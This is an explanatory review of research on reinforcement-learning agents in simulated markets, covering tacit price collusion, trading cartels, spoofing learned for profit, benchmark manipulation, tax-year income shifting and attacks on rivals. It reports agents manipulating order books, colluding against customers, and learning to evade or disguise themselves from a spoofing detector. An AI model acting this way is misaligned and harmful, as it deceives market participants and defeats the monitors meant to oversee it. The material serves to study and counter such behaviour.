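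John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this explanation in a 2024 paper. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, they let agents update their estimates for all prices after each period, including prices the agents had not posted, and prices fell to the competitive level. The agents were myopic, so the threat of punishment could not have kept prices high in either version. The result shows that failure to evaluate untried prices can keep prices high by itself, but not that it does so among patient agents with memory. This way of updating also requires a firm to know what it would have sold at other prices, which a real seller has to estimate.

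The errors of two agents can also reinforce each other. Suppose both agents have dropped to a low price and earn little, so they lower their estimates of that price's profit at about the same time. If those estimates fall below their older estimates for a high price, the agents may raise their prices together, and each then finds the high price profitable because the other has raised its price too. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a mechanism of this kind in 2023 and called it "spontaneous coupling". It requires only that the agents' experiences are correlated because they are learning in the same market, so it can occur without memory or threats.

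If this account is right, two agents' experiences should be less closely linked when one often posts random prices and the other does not. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) tested 1,600 pairs of exploration rates in a market similar to that of Calvano and colleagues. Collusion was strongest at moderate rates and disappeared when only one agent explored. Hansen and co-authors (2020) studied algorithms that keep a running score for each price and cannot punish anyone. According to *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024), prices in that study rose above the competitive level when the sales data contained little noise. This also fits the account, because noise makes two agents less likely to learn the same lesson at the same time.

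Prices can also stay high because agents stop exploring too soon. Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored future profits. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that agents settle on high prices early because they have explored too few alternatives. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and Nikolay Tchakarov asked whether more sophisticated algorithms are responsible for profits above the competitive level.

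Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the role of exploration by giving agents more prices to choose from without training them for longer. If high prices depend on learning a response to each possible deviation, spreading the same amount of training over more states should lower them. Their price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. The difference in measures explains only part of this gap, since a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37 if both firms charge the same price. The rest may come from training, since Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until their policies were stable.

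This experiment does not show that the collusion is accidental. Coordinating on a punishment also takes experience, so both explanations predict weaker collusion when agents have explored each state less. The result does suggest that more training could raise prices, contrary to the idea that agents will compete once they have learned enough.

Tran and Yu found a related bias in Q-learners that trade an asset. These learners stop placing aggressive orders after noise has made those orders look bad. Conventional software can make a comparable mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite 2015 work on systems that estimate demand while ignoring competitors. Such a system can underestimate how many customers a price increase drives away, and so charge too much without any coordination.

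### The objection about time

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel accept that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria but doubt that firms would benefit from it. In *Artificial Collusion* (2026), they find that the learning happens only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and they note that competitors in such simulations are committed to the same algorithm.

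With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods ahead counts about 0.6% as much as a profit now. Learning in Calvano and colleagues' market usually takes hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm that really discounted at this rate would give almost no weight to the profits its algorithm earned after learning, and it would lose money on random prices in the meantime.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this much learning would take several years or more, even if each period lasted only a few minutes. They replied that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their algorithms offline. But offline training may not fully carry over to the market, because each pair of agents develops its own form of coordination. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered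 most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which would still be thousands of periods at real prices.

Faster algorithms weaken the objection. Frick's agents could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and their punishments varied much less between runs than those of Q-learners. If a firm changed its price every minute, 50,000 periods would take about five weeks. A business could plausibly wait that long, although a discount factor of 0.95 per minute would then make no sense as a description of how the firm values future profits.

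### Genuine or spurious collusion

Emilio Calvano and his co-authors returned to the dispute in 2023 with a paper subtitled "Genuine or spurious?". According to a summary by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the paper calls collusion spurious if prices stay high only because the agents have not learned that they could gain by deviating. The main example is agents that start with overly optimistic estimates. Calvano and colleagues had tested this in 2020 by giving agents uniformly high initial estimates and no random exploration, and the agents reached almost the full monopoly profit. The 2023 paper classifies the collusion in the original experiment as genuine because the agents respond to forced deviations and their prices depend on the discount factor.

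Two papers give this view some support. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), Q-learners observed changes in demand, and their prices varied with demand and the discount factor as the theory of collusion predicts. In that theory, a boom increases a firm's immediate gain from cheating, so firms with limited patience have to settle for lower prices during booms. A simple failure to explore would not obviously produce this pattern. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learners learn strategies that coincide with the grim trigger. The proof shows that Q-learning can represent and retain a real punishment, but not that the conditions hold in the standard experiment, in which Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger.

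Other results cast further doubt on the evidence from forced deviations. In 2024, Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learners start a price war after a price increase as well as after a cut, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found the same. Epivent and Lambin note that such a rule is possible in an equilibrium but has no counterpart in known human cartels. When they lowered the list of available prices to below the Nash price, the agents even punished increases towards the Nash price.

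A price drop after any surprise may simply be a return to the prices that had the highest values early in training. In the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the starting table is calculated as if the rival priced at random, and under the demand formula a price of about 1.58 has the highest value in every state. Early training would favour similar prices, because the rival really does price mostly at random then. An agent that has settled at 1.78 and then meets an unfamiliar pair of prices could therefore drop to around 1.58 without having learned anything about punishment. The average response is 1.54, which is slightly lower.

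The return to high prices is also less informative than it seems, because most pairs of fixed policies can be expected to return to their earlier prices even without training. When both policies remember only one period, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs of prices, so the sequence must eventually repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked all 225 starting points for each of their 1,024 pairs of trained agents. In 914 of them, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Pairs of random policies returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Training also made the return faster.

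They then matched the trained agents with a programmed rival that charged a high price and would use the grim trigger if undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and so lost its cooperation for good. The test was harsh, because the agents had never met this rival and may have had little experience of the prices involved, but the result counts against the idea that they had learned a general lesson about punishment. The size of the table did not prevent them from learning one, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write both a forgiving punishment and a permanent one into a table of the same size.

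The most direct evidence concerns profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm Calvano and colleagues' result that a single-period price cut usually loses money, as it did in 92% of pairs. The gain in the first period averaged 0.035, and the later losses averaged 0.208. But den Boer and his co-authors had shown that policies that form neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme can produce this pattern. Showing that no deviation is profitable requires checking all of them, which they did for a market with two prices.

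With 15 prices there are far too many policies to check one at a time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead froze one agent's policy and calculated the best possible policy against it. This gave an average gain of 17.5%, which seems to contradict the average loss of 0.2% from imperfect play that Calvano and colleagues reported. The two calculations probably measure different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the earlier one as a test of whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its usual policy. Their own calculation lets the agent keep deviating and plan around its rival's reactions. When they trained five pairs of agents until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain was still 10.4%.

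How much this matters depends on what "punishment" is taken to mean. The responses make the most obvious form of cheating, a single price cut, unprofitable, so an agent that tried it would have a reason to stop. But a competent rival that could study the policy would find a better plan, which the original agents never tried. The standard Q-learners therefore seem to lie between the two explanations. Their responses partly protect high prices against undercutting, but prices stay high largely because neither agent looks for the deviations that would be profitable.

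### What deep reinforcement learning changes

A Q-table treats 1.77 and 1.78 as unrelated prices, so the agent learns nothing about one from experience with the other. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which generalises between similar situations. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, as a Q-table does, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions. These methods are closer to what a firm might use, and they could in principle remove some of the errors caused by rarely visited table cells.

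In a 2021 study that Schlechtinger and colleagues cite, Matthias Hettich found that DQN agents reached high prices faster than Q-learners. Schlechtinger and colleagues trained groups of three and five agents with DQN and PPO in a different market, where the competitive price was 1.01 and the monopoly price was 1.50. On average, the agents charged more than the monopoly price. Hiding rivals' prices from the agents made little difference.

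Neither result looks like successful collusion. Firms that coordinated well would have no reason to exceed the monopoly price, and an agent that sees only its own price cannot respond to a rival's cut. The design of the experiment may also have contributed to the high prices. Agents choose a change in price, and a formula then adjusts the result to keep prices from becoming negative. The formula also pushes prices up, so an agent at 1.50 that chooses "no change" ends up at 1.70. Of the three available reductions, only the largest would lower its price from there. Schlechtinger and colleagues recognised that the formula could raise prices and tried to offset this by starting each episode at random prices, but that would not remove the upward push within an episode.

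*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies a market in which, in theory, punishment should not work. Its agents resemble airlines that sell a fixed number of seats before a departure date. On the last day, neither airline can be punished later for undercutting the other, so both should compete. Since they would compete on the last day anyway, neither can use that day to punish undercutting on the day before, so they should compete then too. The same argument applies to every earlier day, back to the first day of sales.

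DQN and PPO agents nevertheless learned to collude in this market, though in different ways, and Friedrich and colleagues found that they punished deviations. The agents met the same opponents in many successive sales periods during training, which may have allowed them to adapt to one another in a way the argument doesn't cover. They still colluded after most changes to the training settings, but converged to competitive behaviour when Friedrich and colleagues deliberately made the learning targets unstable. The researchers also cite work by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler with PPO in an endlessly repeated pricing game as evidence that collusion is not limited to Q-learning.

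The market of Calvano and colleagues allows a closer comparison. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of DQN agents there. Instead of the last two prices, each agent saw a summary of up to eight periods: both price levels, whether the rival had been raising or cutting its price, and for how long. The agents' average final price was 1.646, which is well above the Nash price and about 38% of the way from it to the monopoly price, compared with 67% for the Q-learners of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Besides the network, the two groups differed in the information they observed and the actions they could choose. Tran and Yu's language models, trained in the same market, varied even more with the rival they had faced.

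Unlike Q-learners, Banerjee's agents did not punish price increases. When Banerjee held a rival's price two steps higher on the price list for five periods, the other agent raised its own price by 0.099, and when the rival's price was two steps lower, it cut its price by 0.057. Banerjee interprets this as a recognisable form of collusion, in which agents punish cuts and follow increases.

These responses may not be punishment. Two steps on Banerjee's list amount to 0.157, so the agent cut its price by about 0.36 for each unit of the rival's cut. This is within the range of 0.29 to 0.44 that Tran and Yu calculate for a firm interested only in current profit. Each available action also sets the agent's price relative to the rival's current price, such as by matching it or going one step lower. An agent that always matched would follow every cut and increase without having learned to punish.

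Banerjee's results on profit are better evidence. When prices started high, a forced cut of three steps lost money once the rival had responded. Banerjee then changed the market to protect firms that undercut. An organiser collects customers' promises to buy at a low price and gives their business to a seller who accepts that price. The seller keeps these customers for a limited time, even if its rival retaliates. With this scheme in place during training, the same forced cut became profitable, and the average price fell from 11.75% to 6.23% above the Nash price.

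The scheme lowered prices without changing what the agents could observe or do, which is useful whatever caused the high prices. However, the drop in prices does not show what the cause was, because a larger reward for undercutting should lead to more undercutting both by agents that had learned to avoid punishment and by agents that had never discovered that undercutting could be profitable.

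## How trading agents learn to collude and to manipulate prices

Traders who hold the same private information about an asset collude by trading less, because their own orders move the price against them, whereas firms that sell a product collude by charging more. As with pricing agents, it is disputed whether learning traders in simulations hold back because a rival would punish them or because they have misjudged what larger orders would earn. Traders can also profit by misleading others about supply and demand, which an agent that only posts a price can hardly do.

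### The Kyle market

The main experiments on collusion build on a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period the asset takes a new value v, which only the informed traders know. Each of them submits an order without seeing anyone else's. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash, submit a random order. The market maker sees only the total of all orders, y. It cannot tell informed orders from noise, but heavy buying suggests that the asset is worth more than usual, so it sets the price at:

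p = average value + λ · y

The price impact λ is the amount by which each extra unit of orders raises the price. An informed trader who buys x units earns (v − p) · x.

Tran and Yu give benchmarks for a version with two informed traders, in which λ is about 0.47. Suppose the asset is worth one unit more than average. If the traders compete, each orders 0.71 units, the price rises by 0.67 on average, and each earns 0.236. If they form a cartel, each orders 0.53, the price rises by only 0.50 on average, and each earns 0.265, or one-eighth more. But a trader who orders 0.80 while the other keeps to 0.53 earns 0.298 and leaves the other with 0.199. Ordering more is this market's equivalent of undercutting. If the traders could see each other's orders, the threat of permanent competition would deter it at any discount factor above 0.53, by the same formula as for pricing firms.

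They see only the price, which is a poor substitute. The larger order raises the price by 0.125, while noise traders typically move it up or down by 0.47. Reducing the noise would not help, because the market maker would then infer more from each order. If the noise traders' orders shrank to a tenth of their size, the market maker would make the price ten times as sensitive to orders. Informed traders would respond by cutting their own orders to a tenth, and prices would behave exactly as before.

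### Collusion through the price

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, changed the market so that the price can reveal cheating, by adding investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below average. If there are many of these investors, their demand largely determines the price, and the price impact does not depend on the noise.

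In the main experiment, the price impact is about 0.002. When the asset is worth one unit more than average, competing traders order about 167 units each, while cartel members order 125. The most profitable deviation from the cartel moves the price by 0.125. Noise typically moves the price by 0.0002 in the low-noise version, which makes cheating obvious, and by 0.2 in the high-noise version, which makes it hard to detect.

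When cheating is visible, traders can use a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. They all trade cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then return to competitive trading for a while. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational traders cannot sustain collusion this way if noise is high or there are few uninformed investors.

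They then replaced the informed traders with two Q-learners that had no information about the market's structure. Each observed the last price, the last value and the current value, and chose from 15 order sizes. The market maker also learned, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until both agents' strategies had not changed for a million periods. Sessions took from about 20 million to 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, 20 million periods would take almost eight months.

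With low noise, the agents' average profit index was about 0.75. A full cartel earns only one-eighth more than competing traders, so the agents' profits were about 10% above the Nash level. When Dou and colleagues stopped the agents from observing the last price, the index fell to zero. This is good evidence that the agents kept profits high by using past prices.

Forced deviations support the same conclusion. After one agent traded more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next, and both lost money. Dou and colleagues also shifted the price with unexpected noise orders. The agents ignored a very small shift and responded about equally to three larger ones, as agents using a price trigger would. The design may explain part of this pattern, because the agents see the price only as one of 31 levels and cannot respond to a change too small to alter the level. All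 these shifts moved the price against the agents, so the test does not show whether a favourable shift would have caused the same response, as price increases did among Q-learners in the pricing game.

In Dou and colleagues' account, the agents learn this without understanding threats. Early on, rivals order at random, and large orders look best in every state. As exploration fades, both agents trade aggressively, prices move a lot and profits are low, so the agents learn that states following a large price move are worth little. Their estimate of the value of placing a large order after a modest price move then falls, because that order leads to one of those states. Their estimates for small orders hardly change, because they rarely place them. Eventually small orders look better after a modest price move, both agents switch to them, and higher profits reinforce the choice. After a large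 price move, however, the agents still prefer large orders, which become the punishment.

It is less clear whether the punishment is strong enough to deter deviation. Dou and colleagues report that small changes to an agent's policy are unprofitable, but they do not claim that the policies form a full equilibrium. Tran and Yu found in their own low-noise test that Q-learners responded to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

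### Over-pruning

In the high-noise market, Dou and colleagues' agents also earned more than competing traders, but for a different reason. When one agent deviated, the other did not respond. Patience made little difference, although it had raised profits in the low-noise market. Dou and colleagues attribute the profits to "over-pruning", in which agents abandon aggressive orders that looked bad by chance.

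Suppose again that the asset is worth one unit more than average and the rival orders 125. An agent would raise its expected profit from 62.5 to 70.3 by ordering 188 instead of 125. But in the high-noise market, noise typically shifts the profit on the larger order by about 38 in either direction. After an unlucky run, the agent stops placing the larger order, so its estimate of that order's profit stays too low. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the agent keeps placing the order and sees later results. Profits swing more on larger orders, so agents are more likely to abandon them, and when both agents do this by mistake, they end up trading like a cartel.

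The learning rate determines how well the agent averages out the noise. Leaving aside future profits, at a learning rate of 0.01 the typical error in the estimate is about 7% of the one-period swing, or 2.7. At a rate of 0.1 it is about 23%, or 8.6, which is more than the 7.8 that the larger order would gain. Consistent with this, profits in Dou and colleagues' simulations rose with the learning rate, while the speed at which exploration faded had little effect.

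A better learner would therefore earn more against a poor one, but two good learners would compete away much of their profit. When Dou and colleagues let the agents choose their own learning rates, the agents could settle on high ones, which made both worse at learning and more profitable. With high noise, however, the profit index rose as more informed traders joined the market, whereas the paper's proposition predicts a fall.

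Tran and Yu confirmed the over-pruning explanation in the standard Kyle market. Their Q-learners' orders were 86% of the way from the Nash to the cartel level, yet rivals never reacted when an agent deviated, and deviating was profitable. Agents that ignored the future, and so had no reason to fear punishment, traded even less. The bias disappeared when the agents could also update their estimates for orders they had not placed, the same change that removed high prices among myopic pricing agents.

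Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion because they define it by its results: agents earn more than at the Nash level, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The columnist Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues' abstract says there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is about the word and does not affect the measured profits. If collusion requires enforcement, only the low-noise agents might qualify, and the evidence for them is mixed.

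The informed traders' profits come from other participants. In the low-noise market, each informed trader earned about 54 per period, and the uninformed investors lost about 108. In the high-noise market, the informed traders earned the same, but the uninformed investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of these losses would also occur if the informed traders competed, since their profits were only about 10% above the Nash level. Collusion also harms everyone who relies on prices, because the price reveals less about what the asset is worth when informed traders trade less on their information.

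### Selling a holding against a rival

A fund that wants to sell a large holding usually sells it in pieces, because a single large sale would push the price down. Traders call the problem of timing these sales optimal execution. If two funds are selling the same asset, each has a reason to sell before the other's sales lower the price.

A two-step example shows the conflict. Two agents each have to sell 100 shares, and every share sold lowers the price by 0.002 in the same step and by 0.001 in the next. If both sell 50 shares per step, each has a cost of 25 compared with selling everything at the starting price. If one instead sells 58 first and 42 later, its cost falls to 24.8 and the other's rises to 25.4. In the Nash equilibrium, both sell about 56 first, and each has a cost of 25.2. Selling evenly is thus the cooperative outcome, and selling more in the first step is the deviation. Deviating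 reduces an agent's cost by less than 1%, so a learner could easily miss the gain.

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) trained two deep Q-learning agents on a longer version of this problem. The agents' selling schedules were closer to the cooperative outcome than to the Nash level. Both agents still did better than the Nash level when the price was more or less volatile than in training. Lillo and Macrì say only that this "might be compatible" with tacit collusion.

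In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) tested directly for punishment. They used PPO to train ten pairs of agents, with each agent selling 100 units over ten steps. Each agent could see past prices and its own past trades, but not its rival's trades. All ten pairs had costs below the Nash level but above the level from selling evenly. In earlier work, they had found that agents with access to such histories reached these outcomes more often and sustained them for longer.

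Koulouris and Campajola first looked for a deviation worth testing by training a new agent against a rival that followed the average learned schedule and never reacted. The new agent found a more profitable schedule. They then forced one agent in each original pair to make the first trade of that schedule, after which it followed its own policy again. Its rival sold more in steps two to five, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units to sell. In all ten pairs, the deviating agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the deviation.

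As in the pricing game, the response could have been the rival's best reply. To check this, Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar schedules for the rival and found some that would have earned it more and hurt the deviating agent less. The rival was therefore not maximising its profit after the deviation, but this could also be because it had not learned the best response. It earned almost as much by punishing as it would have by keeping to its usual schedule, whereas in the price wars of economic theory the punishing firm loses money too.

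The changes in trading were also tiny, about a tenth of a unit or less per step from a holding of 100. Koulouris and Campajola report that punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 test cases, but the price had almost no randomness and the 500 test episodes for each pair were nearly identical, so the result rests on ten training runs and a single deviation. During training, trades resembling this deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 and then rarer, which Koulouris and Campajola interpret as deterrence taking hold. But random exploration was also declining in that period, which would have made such trades rarer anyway.

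Even so, this is stronger evidence of enforcement than the earlier execution study provided. But it comes from the conditions that most favour enforcement, because with almost no noise, even a very small change in a rival's trading is visible in the price. Koulouris and Campajola list stronger price noise, more agents and other deviations as future work.

### How a search for profit leads to spoofing

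In the Kyle market, informed traders hide what they know by ordering less. In an order book, a trader can also send a false signal. The book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, and some traders treat a surplus of buy offers as a sign that the price is about to rise. A trader who wants to sell can exploit this by placing large buy offers just below the current price and cancelling them once it has sold, which is called spoofing.

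A Q-learner can find this sequence without representing what other traders believe. Suppose it owns shares and places a large buy offer while exploring. The offer earns nothing and costs a small fee, but it raises the price, so the agent gets a larger reward than usual when it later sells. Successive updates raise the estimated value of selling in that state, then of reaching that state, and finally of placing the offer. The offer is instrumental behaviour because its value to the agent comes entirely from the later sale.

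Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested this in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 1,000 traded mainly on their own private valuations of the stock. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand to check that spoofing was profitable in this market. It was, at the expense of the traders who read the order book.

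Byrd then introduced a Q-learner rewarded only for profit. When it could only buy at the current price, sell or do nothing, it earned about $405 a day. When it could also place buy offers just below the current price, refresh them and cancel them, it earned $120,997 a day at its most profitable order size, mostly at the expense of the order-book readers. A neural network that Byrd had trained to recognise his hand-written spoofer gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for an honest program he had also written.

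The agent discovered the spoofing sequence by combining actions that Byrd had supplied. He chose the size and position of the buy offers and told the agent whether the market had moved since it placed them. A hand-written policy had already spoofed using the same actions. The experiment therefore shows that an agent rewarded for profit can learn to spoof from a short list of legal actions, but not how likely it is to do so when it can choose among the many orders available on a real exchange.

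The spoofing also depended on the order-book readers assuming that a surplus of buy offers predicts a rise in price, and continuing to assume it while they lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Traders who relied on their own valuations were not fooled, and on average did slightly better when someone was spoofing, presumably because the order-book readers could no longer exploit them. Traders who learned from their losses might stop trusting the book, and the spoofing agent would then lose its source of profit.

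### Penalising spoofing during training

Byrd used the same neural network to discourage spoofing. It reads the agent's last 20 actions and returns a score Θ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent closed a profitable position, Byrd reduced its reward r to:

r′ = r · (1 − Θ)

A sale that made $1,000 would count as $245 at a score of 0.755, but as $930 at a score of 0.07. In another version, he left the reward unchanged and instead lowered the estimated value of any action that would raise the score, just before the agent chose. The average daily results were:

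| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's profit | Order-book readers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot place or cancel waiting offers | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions available | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Lowered action values | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds compared with an unrestricted agent that placed offers of 2,500 shares. They also eliminated the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses. Byrd thinks those losses occurred when another trader accepted an offer that the agent had meant to cancel.

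The order-book readers' losses cast doubt on Byrd's conclusion that the agents learned to profit without spoofing. These losses fell by almost 90%, but both they and the penalised agents' profits were still about 50 times as large as when the agent could not place waiting offers. Some of the extra profit may come from legitimate use of waiting offers, but an agent that loses reward only when a detector recognises its behaviour can also learn to mislead others in ways the detector misses. Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises. Hiding the agents' offers from the order-book readers would show how much of the profit still depends on misleading them.

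Other work suggests that agents may learn to evade detection. Byrd reports that Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing agent and a detector against each other in 2020, and that the spoofer learned to disguise its orders as ordinary market making. A penalty can also target the way an agent responds to others instead of a recognisable sequence of orders. Koulouris and Campajola describe a 2026 method by Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja that penalises agents for changing their behaviour in response to past events and adds artificial experiences in which deviations go unpunished. In pricing and quantity games, the method reduced collusion and retaliation.

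### Manipulation without deceived traders

Earlier studies differ in how much of the manipulation they built in. In 2016, Enrique Martínez-Miranda, Peter McBurney and Matthew Howard modelled spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem to study what makes it attractive to a trader, so manipulation was part of the problem from the start. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta asked whether an algorithm would find manipulation when its builder had not intended it. In his simulated market, it did, and manipulation was the best strategy it found. He used a genetic algorithm, which varies and selects whole strategies, so his result supports the point about rewarding profit but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

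A trader can manipulate a financial benchmark without deceiving other traders. A benchmark is a published figure, often an average of recent trade prices, that other contracts use to determine payments. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $1,000 for every dollar on the benchmark. If it loses $20 by overpaying for shares but raises the benchmark by five cents, it gains $50 on the contract and $30 overall. Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied this incentive in 2023 with a manipulator trained by deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator gave up some trading profit to gain more on its contracts tied to the benchmark.

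The other traders in the simulation had no stake in the benchmark and followed simple rules, so the manipulator only had to move the prices that went into the average, without changing what those traders believed about the asset. The manipulation harms whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contract, who may never trade in that market. The reward included the contract's payout, so the incentive was explicit from the beginning, and the agent had to discover how to trade on it.

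## Agents in economies with scarce resources, barter and taxes

The pricing and trading agents could influence others only through prices and orders. In a resource economy, agents can also gather materials, make goods and, in some simulations, temporarily remove a rival. Instrumental behaviour is easier to recognise in these simulations because some materials and actions earn no reward themselves. If an agent reliably learns to spend time on them, it probably does so because of what they lead to later.

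### Specialised workers in the AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained four agents to work in a small simulated economy while another learner, the planner, set their taxes. The agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, and buy or sell both for coins. They can also build a house from one unit of wood and one of stone, and more skilled agents earn more coins per house. At the end of each of ten tax years, the simulation collects income tax and shares the revenue equally among the agents.

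An agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility. In a later version of the work, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the formula is:

utility = (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L

C is the number of coins the agent holds and L is all the labour it has done so far. The exponent of 0.77 makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before. Wood and stone are not in the formula, so gathering or buying them is instrumental, whereas an agent that accumulates coins is only collecting reward.

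In the 2020 experiment, the two least skilled agents stopped building and earned their income by selling wood and stone. The most skilled agent mostly built, and the remaining one built several houses early on, then switched to gathering and selling. Nobody had assigned these roles. They arose because the agents earned different amounts from building, with the least skilled earning 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. If wood and stone sold for 6 coins each, the least skilled agent would earn 12 coins by selling a pair but only 11.3 by building with it, which is also more work. The most skilled agent could buy the pair, build a house with it and still keep 10.2 coins.

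The agents' starting positions may have contributed to this division of labour. In one of the 2021 layouts, the least skilled agents start beside the wood and the most skilled start in an empty quarter of the map, which encourages the most skilled to buy. But the 2020 experiment assigned starting positions at random, and the same division was typical there.

### Shifting income between tax years

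The agents also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 50. If four agents share the revenue equally, the 30 coins it saves reduce each agent's refund by 7.5, so it gains 22.5 overall.

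If the rates are reversed, with 10% on the first 100 coins and 40% on the rest, steady earnings cost 20 coins in tax and uneven earnings cost 50. So Zheng and colleagues saw income shifting under the planner's own schedule and one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, in both of which the rate falls over some range of income. They did not see it under a version of the US federal schedule, in which the rate rises throughout.

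Moving income from one year to another is a strategic response to the tax rules, because it builds no extra houses and benefits the agents only by lowering their tax. The agents were able to learn this because they could observe the tax rates, how much of the year had passed and the rate at their current level of income, and because their discount factor of 0.998 made a reward one tax year (100 steps) away count about 82% as much as an immediate one. The behaviour is not deceptive, since the agents really earn the incomes on which they pay tax.

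The evidence that the agents deliberately exploited the tax rule is weaker than it first appears. Zheng and colleagues compared the tax that agents paid with what they would have paid on the same total income spread evenly over the years. When rates fall as income rises, uneven earnings reduce tax even if the unevenness is accidental, for example because an agent ran out of stone. When rates rise with income, the same unevenness increases tax. Agents with no strategy would therefore also save tax under the first schedule but not the second. A better test would be to train agents with the tax year starting 50 steps later and check whether their busy periods moved with it.

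The planner still did well against agents that behaved this way. Its objective was to maximise equality multiplied by total income, and Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 that the planner beat the Saez schedule by 16% on this measure. In the 2021 experiments, its advantage was about 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

In the 2020 study, people also played a version of the game for real money. The human players often blocked each other from areas with wood and stone, or trapped each other in corners, which the trained agents did not do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of trade in the human version. An agent that can sell to its neighbours loses customers if it shuts them out. Training agents without trade would test this explanation.

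### Attacking a rival over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents can attack each other but cannot trade. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam that removes the other agent from the game for a set time after two hits. Neither agent gains or loses reward from the hits themselves, so removing the rival is useful only as a means of collecting more apples.

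After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to the future were also more aggressive. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to aim at a rival, and the rival's absence brings it an extra tenth of an apple in each of the next 25 steps. The present value of those extra apples is 2.2 apples at a discount factor of 0.99, which is more than the agent gave up, but only 0.84 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is less.

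The best evidence that the attacks were instrumental is that agents did not learn to attack, however patient they were, in games with more apples than one agent could collect. Removing a rival in those games brought no extra apples.

Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and get more reward if both are nearby when one catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill there, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Larger networks therefore helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was harder, and did not favour conflict in general. The effect of patience is harder to interpret, because patient agents were also more likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack, where removing a rival plays no part.

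### Exclusion from a shared resource

When more agents share a resource that they can exhaust, attacks can protect the resource as a side effect. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, a picked apple has a 10% chance of returning if more than four apples are nearby, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. Leaving an apple on the ground is therefore instrumental, because it helps to produce more apples.

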